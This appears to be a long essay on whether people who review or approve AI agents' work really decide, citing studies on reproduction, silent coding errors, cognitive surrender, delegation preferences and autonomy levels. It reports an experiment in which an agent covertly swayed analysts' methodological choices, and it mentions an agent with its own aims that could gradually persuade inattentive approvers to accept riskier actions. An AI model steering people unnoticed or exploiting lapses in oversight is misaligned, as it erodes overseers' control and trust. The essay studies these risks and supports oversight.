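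### Reproducing published research

Research is a useful test because people and agents can try to reproduce the same published result. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper using the original data and code, look for coding errors, and propose two further tests of the findings' robustness.

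| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect a paper's claims). This is worrying for anyone who hopes that AI will make people better at checking. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

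Even the human teams were far from reliable. On average, the 103 teams missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about. In the example with a 5% error rate and $1,000 at stake, the bank would lose $6.30 a file by using its reviewer if she caught only 15% of errors instead of 40%. But the errors the teams were looking for had survived publication, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the teams had other tasks to finish the same day. The researchers also earned co-authorship however well they did, which may have reduced their effort.

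The 37% figure is also out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as a lower bound on what AI could do. The figure also doesn't measure an agent working alone, because a person who wasn't allowed to look at the files had to pass them to a chatbot and run its code.

Agents did much better two years later. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two of them on 54 papers, with three runs each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the reproduction tasks correctly, compared with 62.1% for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. The figures fall to 78.0% and 35.8% if an agent has to get every task for a paper right, according to *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026), a blog post on the study. The papers and scoring differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, reproducing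 a paper from its own code may no longer need a team of people.

The two agents differ enough that a firm using the better one might sensibly drop a check that a firm using the other badly needs, even if both say they use "AI agents".

Agents can also work with less information. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave them the original data and a description of the methods for each of 48 papers, but withheld the code and the results. The agents could largely recover the published findings, though performance varied a lot between models and papers.

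### The errors that remain

As with chess programs, the errors that a better agent still makes may be the hardest to see. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared how well agents and chatbots write statistical code. The study distinguishes loud failures, where the code doesn't run or doesn't return every result, from silent failures, where it runs but returns a wrong number. The agent removed almost all of the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones.

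Suppose a chatbot produces ten loud and ten silent failures in every 100 scripts. A researcher notices every loud failure without trying and one in five silent ones, so she catches 12 of the 20. If an agent produces only five failures per 100 scripts, all of them silent, she catches one. The agent fails 75% less often than the chatbot, but the number of failures she catches drops by more than 90%.

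Galiani and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to check the code, even when it seems to work. This is sensible advice if researchers can find the errors that produce no warning in a reasonable amount of time. A researcher who only confirms that the script runs and the numbers look plausible will use up time and catch almost none of these errors. She might catch more with a different check, such as working out one of the results by hand.

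There is also some evidence that agents share habits, which would make a second agent a weaker check. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared two coding agents with human research teams that had analysed the same data. The estimates mostly agreed, but both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on an outcome that researchers had to construct by combining several survey questions. The agents tended to use a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams made more varied choices based on theory.

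This shows that a person might add something when deciding what a concept like "support for welfare" includes, which is closer to a planning decision than to writing code. It doesn't prove that the agents were wrong, because the human teams disagreed among themselves about what belonged in the scale.

People can also introduce errors. According to the blog post on these studies, confirmatory prompting can silently corrupt an agent's output. The term presumably means telling the agent what result one hopes to find. If a loan officer tells the agent that the baker is a good customer before it analyses her accounts, he may get the recommendation he wanted and so influence the decision without improving it.

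### Agents compared with economists

Reproducing a study leaves few choices open because the original researchers have already chosen the question, data and method. Serafin Grundl tested a less restricted task in a 2026 working paper, *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*. According to the abstract, as quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026), AI agents and human economists reached similar median estimates of a causal effect, but the human estimates included more extreme values.

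RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) reports that 146 human teams and three agent systems received the same data and studied how eligibility for DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time employment. They did three tasks, each leaving them less freedom than the last. RM Compare sells a system for comparing pieces of student work and uses Grundl's paper to promote it, but its description of the experiment is useful.

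Grundl then had three AI models rank the submissions in 300 groups of four, each with one human entry and three from AI agents. On average, all three models ranked the two versions of Codex highest, followed by Claude Code and then the humans.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also the models behind two of the competing entries. The third was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 did not rank its own side first, so simple favouritism can't explain the whole ranking. But AI models may all rate thorough, well-organised reports highly, while a human economist might care more about whether the research design makes sense. A blind ranking by experienced economists would be much better evidence.

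The similar medians are harder to dismiss, but they don't establish accuracy either, because nobody knows the true effect of DACA. If the economists tended to make the same mistake, an agent that had learned from their papers would match them by making it too. RM Compare similarly argues that the narrower spread of the AI estimates is an advantage if the common approach is sound, but that if the approach is flawed, the agents will converge on a wrong answer, with fewer differing results to expose it.

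Grundl's comparison of people with agents is evidence against the idea that economists are needed to get a sensible estimate from a given dataset. But it doesn't test whether an economist who reviewed an agent's work would improve it. An economist who is worse than the agent on average could still catch enough of its errors to be worth consulting, as long as she makes different ones.

### Two questions without a known answer

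In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to one type of model has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus paid computing time for experiments. For each question, an author from the original paper then graded the agent's work.

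Both rejected it. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The reviewers objected to poorly justified experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and unclear writing.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics such as credentials and a software bug. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

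The agents mainly failed at planning decisions. One had allowed 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on a single approach after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and neither fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

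The agents sent their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the research. A person could have improved these projects without finding any new faults, by recognising which criticism mattered and telling the agent to start again.

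This is the best evidence here that people still improve some decisions, but it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard on a different approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also argued before that people will stay in control of AI. The team released the reviews, and as much of the agents' work as it could without disclosing an unpublished paper, so that other experts can judge. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

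The experiment also had no human comparison under the same conditions. A researcher with six days might have written a poor paper too, since the original work took months. And because the agents worked almost entirely alone, we can't tell from the experiment how much a little direction would have helped. If an hour of a researcher's time on the first day would have rescued the project, people are very valuable but needed only briefly, whereas if the agents needed help every few hours, they are closer to assistants.

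### What would settle the question

Studies of agents mostly compare people with agents or grade agents working alone. The field still lacks a trial that gives the same consequential cases to current agents alone, to experienced professionals alone, and to professionals who review the agents' work. A fourth group should divide the cases between people and agents by a rule fixed in advance, since that may beat all the others. Random assignment would keep the difficult cases from all going to people.

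Such a trial should count caught errors and wrongful overrides separately, and record how much harm each one prevented or caused. A single accuracy score could stay the same even if a reviewer prevented a few disastrous loans or annoyed hundreds of good customers. The trial should also distinguish reviewers who examined the case and missed the error from those who deferred to the agent without looking, because the remedies are different.

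A study would need many cases to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If an agent is wrong on 2% of files, 1,000 files contain about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors will find about eight, and one who catches 20% will find about four, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Researchers could plant extra errors to get clearer results, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make.

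For loans, the bank could use old files whose outcomes it already knows, as long as the agent hasn't seen them. It would still lack outcomes for the applicants it refused. To learn how many of them would have repaid, it would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally turn down, and accept some losses.

The results would help decide between the competing predictions about who keeps decisions. If only the most experienced reviewers improved on the agent, that would favour the view that a few experts will keep them. If branch assistants with modest training also improved on it, many more workers could have a useful role. If nobody did, even on the most expensive cases, people would have to be kept in these decisions for reasons such as accountability and legitimacy, not better results. People might improve on the agent in setting a lending policy but not in applying it, or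 the reverse, so the trial would have to test both.

The bank would also need to repeat the trial whenever it replaced its agent. With $1,000 at stake, a reviewer who earned the bank $6.20 a file could lose it $5.92 a file after a single upgrade.

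## Whether people who approve an agent's work really decide

A reviewer may catch enough errors to make her work worth paying for and still decide very little. She might correct every wrong figure in the baker's file but never question the agent's choice to judge the bakery on a single year's profit. Her approval is a decision only if she could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it.

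### What approval requires

A bank employee who approves an agent's work really decides only if she sees the evidence that matters, has time to consider it, knows what else the bank could do, and can refuse without a penalty. Zheng and colleagues' conditions for substantive approval mostly concern evidence and the power to override. Time and knowledge of the alternatives are easier to overlook, and a bank can take them away without changing anyone's formal authority.

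Suppose a bank manager has four hours to approve or refuse 60 loans. That gives her four minutes for each, when a proper review takes 20. She must also write an explanation for each refusal, which takes half an hour, but none for an approval. If she refuses six loans, the explanations take three hours and leave about a minute for each of the other 54. She is under pressure to approve even though nobody has threatened her, because refusing takes far more time.

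She also needs to know about options that aren't in the file, such as the smaller loan for a used oven, and be able to arrange them. Otherwise she can only veto, which is useful but limited.

To see the evidence, people may need to look beyond what the agent gives them. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who has AI review the literature and then needs to check whether it overlooked conflicting evidence. She won't find the missing papers by rereading the review. Similarly, someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the system used, which files it opened, and whether the results can be reproduced.

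All of this gets harder when people have many agents to track. In *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker warns that this could cause problems even if nobody misuses the agents and none of them is misaligned.

### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

People may also fail to use the control they have. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A loan officer may follow a wrong recommendation even though the accounts in front of him contradict it, or he may miss a forged invoice because the system didn't flag it and he had stopped checking himself.

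People can trust a machine too little as well as too much. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who worked with CheXpert, a tool that reads chest scans. They often overrode its confident predictions with their own, and often dropped their own better predictions when the tool was uncertain. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped only with the second problem. They couldn't tell when to rely on the tool because it showed them little of how it reached its answers.

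Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use a stronger term, cognitive surrender, for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override both intuition and deliberate thought. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* contrasts this with cognitive offloading, which is using a tool to assist one's own reasoning. A loan officer is offloading when he has a calculator work out the baker's monthly payments, but surrendering when he asks an agent whether to lend and passes along its answer.

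In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and nearly 10,000 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, an oven and a tray cost $110 together, and the oven costs $100 more than the tray. Many people first think the tray costs $10, but it costs $5.

Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people were about 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The drop is evidence of surrender, because people would have solved more of those puzzles on their own. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done didn't remove the pattern.

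The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge points out that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The model's age matters less here than in tests of what AI can do, because the experiments measured how people respond to an answer. A bigger limitation is that participants had little at stake in solving an online puzzle. A loan officer who will have to explain a default to his manager may check the AI's answer more carefully.

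A related study from July 2026 gave people deliberately wrong AI suggestions on difficult questions and always let them answer "I don't know." Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, people who saw a suggestion were much less likely to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. When someone is approving an agent's work, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer, because the file can then go to someone who may know.

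### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All these experiments detect deference by counting mistakes, so they only work for questions with a right answer. Many consequential decisions don't have one. For example, two competent analysts can measure a programme's success differently without either being wrong.

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers in Anthropic's research and fellowship programmes, published a study of such choices, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Anthropic makes the agent they tested, and the results give little support to the idea that its customers stay in charge. The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

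Their task was to evaluate a subsidised advice service for members of a fictional farming cooperative. They received its data and had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

Each analyst faced four choices of method, and for each choice a separate coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The researchers didn't tell the analysts about this. They instructed the agent to make the best honest case for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate of agreement for each choice.

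| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare them | Adjust for differences in their level of productivity, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

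On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time, so the coin flip that decided which option the agent favoured determined fewer than 86% of the choices. Analysts chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

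Such choices can determine the recommendation. Suppose that four fifths of the farms are small and gain 5% from the advice, while the rest are large and gain 1%. If each farm counts equally, the average gain is 4.2%, and the board should extend the service. If the large farms grow three quarters of the crop and the analyst weights by production, the gain is 2%, and the board should end it. Both calculations are correct. Choosing between them depends on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total harvest, which is a judgment in the economists' sense.

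Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then opposed them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. The 6% is a baseline for how often people change their minds anyway, so the agent caused most of the switching. This is stronger evidence of the agent's influence than the 86%, which includes analysts who may have had no preference to begin with.

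More experience didn't reliably protect people, and neither did education, trust in AI or a high opinion of their own expertise, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The study it describes had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between veterans and newcomers.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had swayed this 52% about as much as the analysts who gave it more credit. Most analysts remembered which options they had chosen, so poor memory doesn't explain this.

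People who repeat an agent's argument without crediting it aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. When asked to justify a method, they give the reasons for it and may see no need to say who thought of them first. But Turner is right that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A bank would learn little by asking its managers whether they made their own decisions.

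### The final recommendation

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations at random, but had less influence on this choice. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. After adjusting for differences between participants, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large in the expected direction about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-tailed, so it counted only effects in that direction. Counting both directions would raise the figure to roughly 14%, making the evidence weak.

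The agent had less room to sway the analysts at this stage because they had an estimate and the board had set a threshold. An analyst who had calculated a gain of 2% could hardly recommend extending the service, whatever the agent said. The agent may have made analysts more likely, by about 23 points, to recommend the opposite of what their own estimate implied, but this too could be due to chance.

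But the estimate already reflected the agent's earlier influence. Using only the four coin flips on method, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it should be repeated with new participants. If the result holds up, an analyst could reject the agent's advice about the recommendation and still reach the conclusion made likely by the agent's choices of method.

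The 11 analysts who worked without an agent are of little use as a comparison because they had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average. Six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65, but their choice to work alone and lack of experience may explain these gaps. Whether deferring to an agent makes decisions more accurate is also a separate question from who decides, since an analyst can avoid every coding error and still leave the choice of method to the agent.

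The researchers also studied one task in one profession, and made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect. An agent that mentions an option in passing would probably sway fewer people.

### When following the agent is reasonable

TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a sound argument for a defensible option without giving up their independence. That is a fair objection to the way many people will read the 86%. If two methods are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one the agent suggests, and would waste time deliberating over the choice. Even someone who abandons a stated preference may have heard a better argument than her own.

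That defence still has some force, but it is weaker because a coin flip decided which side the agent argued. Many of the analysts the agent persuaded to weight by production would presumably have accepted its case for counting farms equally if the coin had landed the other way. They responded to reasons, but only for one side. An expert who knows that a question has two sides should ask for the opposing argument before she changes her mind, at least when the answer could decide whether hundreds of farms keep a service.

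Experts also defer to colleagues. A junior economist usually adopts her co-author's favourite method, and few people would say that she has given up her judgment. The experiment had no group working with a human colleague under the same instructions, so it can't show that agents sway experts more than people do. But colleagues prefer different methods. If 100 teams each follow a colleague, and half of the colleagues prefer each method, about 50 teams will use each. If all 100 use the same agent, it always prefers one method, and it sways them as strongly as in the experiment, 86 will choose that method. To anyone reading their reports, this would look like a consensus among 86 independent teams.

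An agent can also influence the method without changing the outcome. If small farms gained 6% and large farms 5%, the service would pass the board's test under either weighting, so an agent that chose the weighting would not have affected what happened to the farms. The experiment used options that could change the result, but many choices in ordinary work are less important.

Even so, whether it was reasonable to follow the agent is a separate question from who made the decision. A patient may be wise to let her surgeon pick the technique, but the surgeon still picks it. A bank could likewise be right to let an agent choose how to assess firms. But the manager's signature on the letter wouldn't mean that she had made that choice, and it would be wrong to tell the baker that she had.

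### Who takes the blame

A person who approves an agent's work may be blamed when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming them protects the technology and the company behind it.

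One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Much of the blame later fell on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but they were poorly prepared to avoid them because automation had given them little chance to practise this kind of flying.

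The manager with four minutes per file is in a similar position. If the baker defaults, the bank can point to her approval, which gives it less reason to ask why the agent left out half of the relevant facts or why she had so little time. Holding her responsible might make her more careful if she had 20 minutes per file, but with four it mostly changes who gets punished.

Elish's argument applies less clearly to the analysts. They had the data and the training to question the agent, so it would be fairer to hold them responsible for their reports. How fair that is depends partly on whether they could have known the agent was swaying them, and most of them apparently didn't notice.

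### Telling agreement from deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. A further experiment could test this by varying the agent's reasons separately from its recommendation. The table shows invented results for two extreme cases.

| What the analyst receives | Follow the agent if reasons persuade them | Follow the agent if they just go along |
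|---|---|---|
| A recommendation without reasons | 55% | 84% |
| A recommendation with a strong argument | 86% | 86% |
| A recommendation with an argument that an expert should see through | 52% | 85% |
| A recommendation with strong arguments for both options | 56% | 84% |

The 2026 experiment tested only the second row, where the two cases look the same. The other rows distinguish them, because someone weighing reasons should respond when the reasons get worse or when she hears the other side. Analysts might follow a recommendation without reasons because the agent has usually been right. That could be sensible, but they would still be leaving the choice to the agent.

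The researchers should also record each person's view before the agent gives its own, so they can measure whether it changes. Interviews afterwards would help if the researchers asked how different choices might have changed the conclusions. Turner says that before he puts his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. An analyst can explain why the choices fit by repeating what the agent told her, but to explain how the conclusions might change, she has to know what the other options would have shown.

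The bank could run the same test on old loan files, so that no customer suffers from a deliberately weak argument. It should give half of its managers four minutes a file and the other half 20. If the managers with 20 minutes rejected many more of the weak arguments, the bank would know that its managers can judge an agent's reasoning but that it hasn't been giving them enough time.

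## How the design of a partnership changes what people decide

Giving managers more time is one way to make their approval count. Another is to change what the agent asks them, and when.

Suppose the baker got her loan and now needs flour for a larger bakery, about $60,000 worth a year. Her agent can find mills, request quotes, negotiate by email and sign contracts. During the talks, the cheapest mill offers her 8% off if she buys all her flour from it for three years. She would save $4,800 a year, but she would have to keep buying even if the flour got worse or her biggest customer left.

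Deciding whether the saving is worth being tied to one mill takes judgment in the economists' sense, because it depends on how much she minds those risks. As the owner, she has formal authority over the contract under any partnership design, but under some designs she never gets to consider the three-year offer.

### Five designs for one contract

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role they leave to the user. The user is an operator who directs the work at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. Grading automation is a much older idea, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The table pairs each of five designs for the flour contract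 with the closest of Feng and colleagues' levels.

| Design | Closest level | Who picks the mills | Who negotiates | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker decides with advice | 1 (operator) | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Both draft together | 2 (collaborator) | Both | Both | Baker |
| The agent proposes a plan for approval | 3 (consultant) | Agent, with her approval | Agent, within the plan | Agent, within the plan |
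| The agent asks before each action | 4 (approver) | Agent, one approved step at a time | Agent, one approved message at a time | Agent, with her approval |
| The agent acts under supervision by exception | 4 or 5 (approver or observer) | Agent | Agent | Agent, unless she or a rule stops it |

If the baker only takes advice from the agent, she phones the mills herself and hears about the three-year offer directly. She holds every stage, but the agent can still influence her. If she asks it to compare the quotes and it ranks them by price per kilo, the three-year contract comes first. She may also phone only the two mills she already knows, so holding every stage doesn't guarantee her good options. The work might take her ten hours. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who want to build their own skills.

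When she and the agent draft together, she can edit its plan, divide up the work and take over any part of it. She might talk to the mills while the agent drafts the contract. She has the least control over the parts she leaves to the agent. If it writes 14 pages while she is on the phone, its termination clause will stand unless she reads that far. She also has to learn which jobs to give it, and at first she doesn't know what it does well.

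Under plan approval, the agent might propose to ask six mills for quotes, rank them by price and negotiate with the cheapest two. She can object that price isn't everything, which changes all the later work. But she may not notice that a good mill is missing from the list, and the three-year offer arrives only after she has approved the plan. If the plan's goal is to get the lowest price, the agent could accept the offer without departing from the plan. Feng and colleagues' level-3 agent would keep consulting her throughout the work, so a design in which the agent seeks approval only once, at the start, gives her less say than level 3 implies.

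An agent that asks before each action gives her the most chances to say no. It might ask 60 times for permission to do things like open a mill's website, send an email or fill in a form. One of those times, it asks her to approve a reply to the cheapest mill, and the second paragraph of that reply accepts the three-year term. She can refuse any step, but the agent never asks whether she wants to be tied to one mill. The decision may also build up over several steps. If the agent turns down the other five mills one at a time, each email looks minor, but after the fifth she has only one mill left.

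An agent that asks about everything fits the autonomy levels badly. It has less autonomy than a level 4 agent, which consults its approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, yet the person it asks still does little more than say yes or no. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

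Under supervision by exception, the baker might let the agent sign any contract that costs at most $65,000 a year and lasts at most one year. The limit on length would stop the agent from signing the three-year contract, even while she was asleep. If she hadn't thought to set that limit, she would find the signed contract in the agent's log. How much she controls depends on what she foresaw and on how easily she can undo decisions she didn't foresee. At level 5 she could read the log and switch the agent off, but that wouldn't cancel the contract.

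### What autonomy levels leave out

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

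Limiting the agent's tools may be more reliable for the baker than promising herself to pay attention. If the agent has no access to the signing software, it can't sign, even if she approves its requests carelessly. She would still have to watch its emails, because a written acceptance might bind her too.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would first let the agent work alone, then involve a user more and more until it passed. But this test seems to undo their own distinction between autonomy and capability. An agent that could buy flour by itself would count as level 5, even if its developer had designed it to consult the baker. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which will shrink as agents improve, even if the baker still wants as much say.

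### How much involvement workers prefer

The Human Agency Scale focuses instead on the person's role. At H1 the agent does the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input to do its best work. At H3 the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement. Different tasks suit different levels, so a higher level isn't meant to be better.

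*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale in a Stanford study of 844 computer-based tasks from 104 US occupations. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers rated tasks from their own jobs after a short spoken interview about their work. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks by what agents could do at the time.

In 47 of the 104 occupations (45%), workers chose equal partnership more often than any other level. On 47.5% of tasks, workers preferred more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, so the experts gave the higher rating on the remaining quarter. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

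The wording of the survey makes these results harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues report the ratings as the level of collaboration workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker could think a task needs a lot of collaboration and wish it didn't, or want to keep a task she knows an agent could do alone. The gap between workers and experts may therefore be partly a disagreement about what agents can do. The experts also agreed only moderately among themselves, scoring about 0.51 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

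The interviews give some idea of why workers want to stay involved. About 28% of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work. Within that group, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, and 16% felt it lacked human qualities, a category that included wanting to keep control of decisions. Doubts about accuracy should fade if agents improve, so many workers might accept less involvement later. Fewer workers mentioned wanting control, which would be a reason to stay involved even with a perfect agent.

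Involvement also differs from control. Suppose the baker's agent negotiates the contract while she checks delivery dates and compares flour samples. They share the work equally, which is roughly H3, but the agent settles the terms. If she instead spends one minute telling it never to sign for longer than a year, her involvement is closer to H2, but she has made the most consequential choice herself.

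### Delegating the work but keeping the decision

A more recent survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), separated these things better. In it, 289 US adults who had used AI each considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

Respondents chose "the entire amount" of automation in 15% of cases and "none" in 16%, so about 69% of answers fell in between. Full automation was most popular for communication (25%) and travel (21%), and less popular for workplace tasks (11%) and physical health (10%). Opinions were split on personal finance, where 17% wanted full automation and 19% wanted none.

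People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. But once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for trust and other factors, people who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted just as much automation as everyone else. This makes sense if collaboration can mean a few important conversations while the agent does most of the work. The baker could want the agent to do 90% of the buying and still want to discuss the contract's length with it.

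Many participants described an arrangement like this in their own words. One wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and conclude that people treat how much work an agent should do and who should have authority as separate questions.

The written answers support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Only 8.8% of them included an explicit request for review, approval, an override or the final say. Other participants may have taken a final say for granted, because they were asked how they wanted the AI to do the task, not who should decide. The participants also probably liked AI more than most people do, since 62% had a positive attitude towards it.

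What people do with AI may differ from what they say they want. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, from April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them (H4), and the AI worked alone or nearly alone in 18% (H1 or H2). The AI worked mostly alone in 59% of conversations about making presentations, but in 5% of those about personal medical guidance.

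Of the chatbot conversations that contained a task to assess, 56% concerned something consequential or high-stakes. As the stakes rose from lowest to highest, the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4, and the share of people who mainly used the answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

On the highest-stakes tasks, though, people reworked the AI's answer less often than on tasks one step below (52% against 60%), and they asked the AI to explain it more often. The researchers worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. It could also be sensible, since someone who doesn't understand a legal contract should have it explained before changing it.

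The 72% comes from conversations outside Anthropic's agent products, so it doesn't show that people lead when they work with agents. With a chatbot, the person still takes most of the actions. If the baker asks it about the three-year offer, she still has to write to the mill herself. Most people also gave the chatbot broad goals and often asked for the whole result at once, which leaves it many choices about method even when the person "leads".

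The measurement has problems too. An AI model classified the conversations. For each measure, the researchers had tested the model's instructions on ten conversations and adjusted them until it got all ten right. They then checked on a larger set that the classifications varied, but not that they were correct. Anthropic supplied the data and ran the analysis, although the Stanford researchers drew their own conclusions.

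### When departing from the system needs a defence

The baker chose her own agent and can change how it works. Most employees can do neither, so the design on paper may be a poor guide to how much they decide. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers who dealt regularly with AI or automated systems in health care, finance and management. They found that the systems played three roles, which they call assistant, arbiter and manager.

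Doctors used software as an assistant that flagged something on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and overriding it was a normal part of their work. In banks, the software was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and staff then explained the result to customers. Two branch managers described applicants whose past bankruptcies came from medical costs or natural disasters, but the system gave the managers little opportunity to record this or change the outcome.

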